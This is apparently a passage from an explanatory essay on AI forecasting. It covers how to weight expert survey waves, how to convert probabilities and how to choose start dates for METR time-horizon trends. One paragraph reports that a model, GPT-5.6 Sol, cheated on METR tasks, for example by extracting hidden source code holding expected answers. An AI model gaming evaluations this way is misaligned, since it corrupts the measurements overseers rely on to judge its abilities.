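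The passage of time can't explain the recent changes. If respondents in 2022 had a constant hazard in mind and learned nothing more, their 50% year should have moved from 2060 to about 2061 by the next survey, but it moved to 2047. The small change from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey is harder to interpret. Under a constant hazard, the date would have moved to 2067, so an answer of 2060 would mean that respondents' views had shifted towards earlier dates. If respondents expected the hazard to rise in a straight line from zero, the date should have stayed at about 2061, so an answer of 2060 would mean that their views had barely changed.

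Part of the change could come from different people answering. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues, up from two. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the added venues probably explain little of the 13-year change. The response rate was 15% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and 10% in 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest wave, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which invitees are drawn.

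### What an old wave adds

Once a new survey wave is available, older waves should get almost no weight in an average. AI Impacts asks nearly identical questions each time, and people who answered in December 2024 could take account of everything publicly known in October 2023. Including older answers can reduce sampling noise, but 1,714 people answered the HLMI question in 2023, so that noise is already small compared with the change between waves. Averaging waves also doesn't remove errors they share, such as framing effects.

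Averaging the four 50% years gives 2052 or 2053, later than the year from either of the last two waves. Someone who has seen the latest answers would have no reason to return to that date unless they thought the recent respondents had overreacted.

Extrapolating the revisions instead would assume that researchers reliably update too little, but three revisions, made by different groups of people, are too few to establish that, and the first was only a year. Such a habit would justify the kind of negative weight on old forecasts described earlier. The date moved five years earlier in the 14 months before December 2024, and at the same pace it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026.

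Older survey waves are useful for filling gaps in the newest one. The 2023 wave has detailed public data, including separate answers for each framing, while press reports of the 2024 wave give mostly summary figures. A forecaster can take the central estimate from the 2024 wave and use the 2023 data for the shape of the distribution around it. An analyst can also score the oldest wave's forecasts for milestones that have had time to happen.

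### Changed minds and changed membership

A panel that questions the same people twice can show whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026.

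The repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Panelists assigned a probability to each level AI might reach by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

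New members can't have caused this rise, because the comparison leaves them out. A moving window can't have caused it either, since both questions were about 2040. The gap between the two groups also fell, from 0.36 to 0.17.

The averages don't show that individual answers moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. News alone should move well-informed people in broadly the same direction, so some of these large changes may be noise. If so, a person's earlier answer deserves some weight alongside the later one. Panelists who left may also have changed their minds by more or less than the matched group did.

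None of this converts directly into a chance of HLMI. A rise of 0.2 points on a scale of social impact doesn't correspond to any particular change in hazard. The panel supports the more limited conclusion that informed people became somewhat more impressed by AI's prospects over those nine months. The last AI Impacts wave predates that change.

### Scoring the short-range answers

Experts in the 2016 survey made forecasts about narrower tasks as well as HLMI, often by giving the probability of success within ten years. To score those answers in early 2023, an analyst had to estimate how much of each ten-year probability applied to the first seven years.

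One way to convert a ten-year probability into a seven-year one is to assume that it grows in a straight line, which turns 90% into 63%. Assuming a constant hazard instead gives 1 − 0.1^0.7, or 80%. If the milestone had happened by year seven, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.14 with the straight line and 0.04 with the constant hazard. If it had not, the scores are 0.40 and 0.64. The constant hazard therefore does better on average only if more than about 71% of such milestones had happened. For a ten-year probability of 50%, the two methods give 35% and 38%, so the choice hardly matters.

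Neither assumption suits every milestone. Some tasks need a series of earlier advances, so less of the risk falls in the first seven years than even a straight line implies. The fixed-probabilities answers are easier to score early because many of their dates have already passed, although analysts still have to interpolate between them. The ten-year windows end in 2026, so the fixed-years answers no longer need interpolation. Analysts should include the milestones that did not happen, because scoring only the early successes would make the respondents look too cautious.

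Later answers to the same questions give some indication of how accurate the 2016 respondents were. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, later waves predicted later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. Predicted dates tend to move later when time passes without success, so this doesn't prove that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts always predict AI progress will come later than it does.

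More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too low. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, during which OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Averaging all 421 responses would mix forecasts made before and after the announcement, even though they were all collected within two months.

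LEAP has a similar case. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14%. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader noted in a comment on that post that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them. The forecast therefore missed by a few problems on one small test.

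In spring 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median forecast and nearly matched the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

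Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR had reported about the same rate for the period since 2019, so the experts' median matches an extension of the older trend. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon, 2030, is harder to explain. If a model reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the same doubling time would put an eight-hour model in the autumn of 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or the two medians came from people with different views.

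Anyone who reuses the end-2026 forecast after May 8 should at least remove the outcomes that have become impossible. The record can't fall below 3.1 hours unless METR revises its measurement, so any probability a panelist placed below that level has to move above it. This raises the median even before the forecaster uses the Mythos result to reassess the trend.

These misses show that a published median can be out of date within weeks, but they don't translate into a correction for HLMI, because a benchmark measures performance on a limited set of problems, while HLMI requires machines to do every task. Medians can also hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a LEAP question on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put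 the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

### Different definitions and different questions

AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", which requires that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents expected this much later than HLMI, although the two sound similar because occupations consist of tasks. In 2023 the 50% year was 2116 for full automation and 2047 for HLMI. In December 2024 the years were 2098 and 2042.

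Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI question produced an earlier date than the automation question. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, and the automation question came after several questions about particular jobs. Adamczewski recommends treating the two as versions of one question and weighting them equally, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 when using medians. Of seven academic papers he checked that cited either 2023 result, six gave only the HLMI date, so a forecaster who takes a survey date from another paper has probably seen only the earlier one.

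An apparent change in forecasts over time sometimes reflects a change in the survey questions. A different team surveyed AI researchers in 2019 but reworded many of the questions and the definition of HLMI. Much of the 2019 data therefore can't be compared directly with the 2022 results, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Converting the time span won't fix this, and placing the 2019 answers between the 2016 and 2022 waves would suggest a trend that partly reflects wording.

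LEAP defines AGI differently again, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is easier to achieve than HLMI in several ways, because it leaves out physical work and lets the system cost more than a person. Even so, LEAP's median year of 2050 is later than the latest AI Impacts date.

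That 2050 is also a conditional date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would come by 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050, and the unconditional chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Experts also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039, which makes 20% overall and, with a constant hazard, about 8% for the next five years. This is less than half the 17.5% from the latest AI Impacts wave, for what looks like an easier target. (Multiplying medians is approximate, since they may come from different people.)

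The panelists were forecasting whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, which isn't strictly the same as forecasting AGI. A vote gives the organisers a way to settle the question, since there is no accepted test for AGI. But panelists might take years to agree that a system meets the definition, or a majority might accept one that doesn't. A forecaster interested in AGI itself has to allow for both possibilities, and for changes in who sits on the panel.

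Percentages cause further trouble when they could be either probabilities or shares of votes. *Introducing LEAP* summarised one result as a 23% chance of a "rapid" progress scenario by 2030, and a commenter objected that this misreported the answers. The distinction matters whenever panelists predict how the panel will vote. One panelist may be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so think a majority for it is practically impossible. Another may see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and otherwise expect no votes for it. Both predictions give an expected vote share of 23%, but only the second panelist's 23% is the probability of an event, which is what a hazard conversion requires.

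### A five-year probability from the 2023 survey

Suppose a forecaster in October 2026 wants the chance that HLMI becomes feasible by October 2031, given that it is not feasible yet. The 2023 survey took place three years earlier, so the forecast window runs from three to eight years after the survey.

In the fixed-years framing, the median answer was a 10% chance within ten years. Half of those years fall in the window, so a constant hazard gives 1 − 0.9^(1/2), or 5.1%. A hazard that rises linearly from zero gives 5.6%.

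The median fixed-probabilities answers were five years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, which implies a hazard of 2.1% per year for the first five years and 3.9% per year for the next 15. Two years of the window fall in the first period and three in the second, so the cumulative hazard is 2 × 0.021 + 3 × 0.039, or about 0.16, and the probability is 14.8%.

The framing changes the result by almost ten percentage points, while the shape of the hazard changes it by half a point. There is no good reason to prefer either framing, so the forecaster can average the two cumulative hazards. This gives a cumulative hazard of 0.106, or a probability of 10.1%.

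The December 2024 wave then supplies a newer level. The 50% year moved from 24 years away to 18, which under a constant hazard means a hazard one-third higher. Multiplying 0.106 by 4/3 gives 0.142, or 13.2%, with 6.8% and 19.2% for the separate framings. The 2023 survey gets no further weight of its own, because its remaining contribution is the shape of the curve and the size of the framing gap. (The result is below the 17.5% in the earlier table mainly because it uses median answers, while AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities.)

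The forecaster still has to combine the survey with current evidence. Suppose their own estimate is 25%, based on recent measurements and made without looking at any survey. Giving the survey's 13.2% a weight of 0.3 produces a combined forecast of 0.3 × 13.2% + 0.7 × 25%, or about 21.5%.

The survey gets less than half the weight because its newest answers are 22 months old, its results nearly triple with a change of wording, and several panels have recently underestimated progress on benchmarks. It still gets more than a token weight because more than a thousand researchers answered independently of the forecaster, and because the question covers every human task, including many that no benchmark measures. A weight of 0.1 would give 23.8% and a weight of 0.5 would give 19.1%, so changing the weight affects the final number less than changing the question's framing affects the survey result.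 If the forecaster had already used the survey to reach 25%, the survey's weight should be zero.

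## Choosing which past data to use for AI capability trends

A forecaster can turn a benchmark trend into a milestone probability by choosing a start date for the data, fitting a growth rate, extending the trend to the milestone level, and adding uncertainty about the arrival date. With METR's time horizons, changing only the start date can move the probability of reaching a milestone within 12 months from 2% to 56%.

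### From a trend to a milestone probability

If a time horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The forecaster plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. A logistic curve would need an estimate of where growth will stop, and METR has seen no slowdown on which to base that estimate.

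With a current horizon H₀, a milestone H and a doubling time D, the expected wait is

D × log₂(H/H₀).

The milestone is a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, so the milestone is log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings away. The table uses the doubling times METR published in January 2026 for three start dates. It is based on the assumption that the arrival date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of six months.

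| Data used | Doubling time | Expected wait from February 2026 | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 24.5 months | 2% |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 16.3 months | 24% |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 11.1 months | 56% |

Equal weights on the longest and shortest series give a probability of 29%. The forecaster should average the probabilities, not the doubling times. Averaging the two doubling times gives a wait of 17.8 months and a probability of only 17%, because it leaves out the possibility that the fast trend is right.

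These numbers are illustrative. They assume a six-month spread, and with a 12-month spread the two extremes would be 15% and 53%. The doubling times are also not strictly comparable with the starting level of 12 hours, because only the starting level reflects METR's March 2026 correction to its method.

The rolling 12-month probability would rise to about 45% even if, by August 2026, no model had reached 167 hours and the forecaster had learned nothing else. The weight on the fast trend would fall from 50% to 44%, but the window would now cover months 6 to 18, when that trend makes the milestone most likely.

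### Evidence for a break in 2024

The simplest evidence is that the doubling time in METR's own series shortens as the start date moves later. OpenAI's release of o1 in December 2024 is a separate reason to expect a change around then. It was the company's first "reasoning model", a type that works through a problem at length before answering.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also shows faster progress. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the growth rate as 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024 and 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version since August 2025.

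As a rule of thumb, a gain of about five points on the index has accompanied each doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every 130 days, which matches METR's rate since 2023 but is much slower than its rate since 2024. The index is therefore stronger evidence for a break in the trend than for the fastest slope.

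The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). That estimate relies on METR's scale, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's trend. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a later result from the institute's own tests, on a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building and expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

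This is good evidence that the institute underestimated progress in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2024. On a test with one pass mark, one model can fail every attempt and the next can pass every attempt, even if the underlying ability grows steadily.

### Reasons to doubt the fastest slope

The shortest series has few points. METR's January update covers 14 models, including two 2023 versions of GPT-4, and 11 of the 14 were the best available when they came out. METR gives no confidence interval for the doubling time since 2024. For the doubling time since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days on the new set of tasks and 129 to 211 days on the old set, and only the old set's interval includes the full-series doubling time.

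Forecasters also choose the start date after seeing the data, so someone who picks the fastest of three slopes will tend to overstate the growth rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. A forecaster committing to a start date then would have had little reason to discard the older data.

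Results from the newest models do little to settle the question because METR's tasks are too short for them. Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to set an upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

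At least one other series shows no break. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different set of machine-learning tasks and finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. But language models estimated its task lengths, and its data start too late for a comparison with progress before 2023.

### A changed process or a changed yardstick

A steeper trend line can mean that AI is improving faster or that the measurements have changed. In the second case, the remedy is to recalculate the old results by the new method, as when an event's definition changes.

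METR's January update shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a measured trend. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for older models (two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%) and raised them for newer ones (GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%). The change of tasks accounted for about half the difference between the doubling time for the full series and the doubling time since 2023.

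The March correction worked in the opposite direction. METR (2026) models the chance that an AI completes a task of length t as

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until March, the calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling. The series since 2024 spans roughly six doublings, so the correction probably lengthens its 88.6-day doubling time by only about 5%.

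Other choices change the estimate for Opus 4.6 more. If METR counts every task under 15 minutes as a success for the model, its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though this improves its results. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the estimate for long tasks.

Excluding METR's public tasks lowers the figure from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. Correcting errors in the estimated task lengths could also lower the original figure by 25% to 40%, although METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.

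The next table repeats the worked example with different starting values.

| Starting value for Opus 4.6 | Doublings to 167 hours | Chance within 12 months, trend since 2019 | Chance within 12 months, trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (bottom of interval) | 5.1 | Below 1% | 32% |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks) | 4.5 | Below 1% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 2% | 56% |
| 66 hours (top of interval) | 1.3 | 71% | 91% |

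A different measurement problem is how to score a model that cheats. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An analyst can count such attempts as failures or successes, or leave them out, and METR found that the result depends heavily on this choice. A forecaster who adds this model to a trend therefore needs to know how METR scored it and should apply the same rule to earlier models.

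The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. William Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

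This affects the series since 2024 because that series begins with models in the easy range. METR's estimates put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about 5 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November 2025. Both steps are three doublings, but the first took about seven months and the second almost twelve. The second step implies a doubling time of 118 days, which would lower the worked example's 56% to 32%. These are rough calculations from pairs of models. They also don't rule out a real break in the trend, since GPT-4 was already at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and the best models took 14 months to get from there to about 5 minutes, a small part of the easy range.

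A 167-hour milestone is also far beyond what METR's January tasks can measure. None of them takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. In its February 2026 progress report, METR said the expanded set was already nearly saturated, and since May its tracker has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecaster using this milestone has to specify which tasks and scoring rules will decide whether a model has reached it.

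### Newer measurements

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal also relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

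This allows a rough test of the three January slopes, because METR calculated them before GPT-6 Astra existed. OpenAI released the model in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from 12 hours gives about 25 hours by September with the trend since 2019, about 37 with the trend since 2023, and about 62 with the trend since 2024. If a work week is 40 hours, the trend since 2023 was the closest. One model on a different set of tasks isn't enough to choose between the slopes, but the result doesn't support using only the fastest.

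The newer level of 40 hours also makes the start date less important, because the 167-hour milestone is only 2.1 doublings away. A forecaster in early December 2026, with the same six-month spread and no sign that a model had reached the milestone, would get a 12-month probability of 59% from the slowest trend and 90% from the fastest. Equal initial weights on the two trends give about 72%. These figures depend on an uncertain, second-hand estimate of GPT-6 Astra's horizon and don't account for any later model.

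Measurements of real work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which matches Naam's adjusted estimate of OpenAI's current figure.

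OpenAI's series covers only seven months, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved. If so, the true growth was faster than these figures suggest. Naam's estimate for Google, at the same 80% success rate, is about nine minutes. Epoch AI found a similar gap between benchmarks and work when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

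These results are no reason to lower the forecast for a question about METR's tasks. But METR's trend is the wrong measure for forecasting whether AI can do a month of a researcher's work, whichever start date is used.

### A possible second break in October 2025

METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic after October 2025, so even data from 2024 may be stale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

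How long a faster rate will last depends on its cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. He adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with competitors. Catching up would raise Anthropic's growth rate without changing the rate at the frontier.

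The forecaster also has to decide whether the scores jumped once or began to rise faster. A jump of one doubling shortens the wait by one doubling time, however distant the milestone is, while a steeper slope shortens every remaining doubling. At METR's rate since 2023, the 3.8 doublings in the worked example take 16.3 months. The jump reduces this to 12.0 months, and a slope 1.63 times as steep reduces it to 10.0. For a milestone eight doublings away, the wait is 30 months with the jump and 21 with the steeper slope.

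Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the trend had not changed. METR's report added scores for unreleased models, and those scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with several selections of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data well, so part of the 1.9 figure may come from a jump that will not continue.

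### How forecasters changed their assumed rates

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had to choose a start date for the trend in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. As she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Reaching that in 12 months would require the horizon to double about every five and a half months. The rate since 2024 would have given about 90 hours.

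Within a month, Cotra thought her 24-hour forecast was too low, because Opus 4.6 had been measured at 12 hours. That left only one doubling, with ten months of the year remaining. On private tasks alone, the measurement was 7 hours, which would have been close to the path she had assumed. The November report of about a work week suggests that her forecast was too low anyway, but the February measurement was weaker evidence for this than it first appeared.

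The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, adopted a shorter doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo went further and wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, seemed likely "in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the project's November update and puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

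According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate of about 2 is well above that range, though METR considers values as low as 1.3 plausible. Mowshowitz argues that a forecaster who revised substantially after the report had missed earlier signs, such as Anthropic's own estimate, six weeks earlier, of at least 1.5.

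Several of these revisions respond to the same report, so treating each as separate support for a faster trend would count METR's evidence more than once. Outsiders also can't check most of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic thought the published version was "missing too much", and that Cotra herself called for far more concrete evidence.
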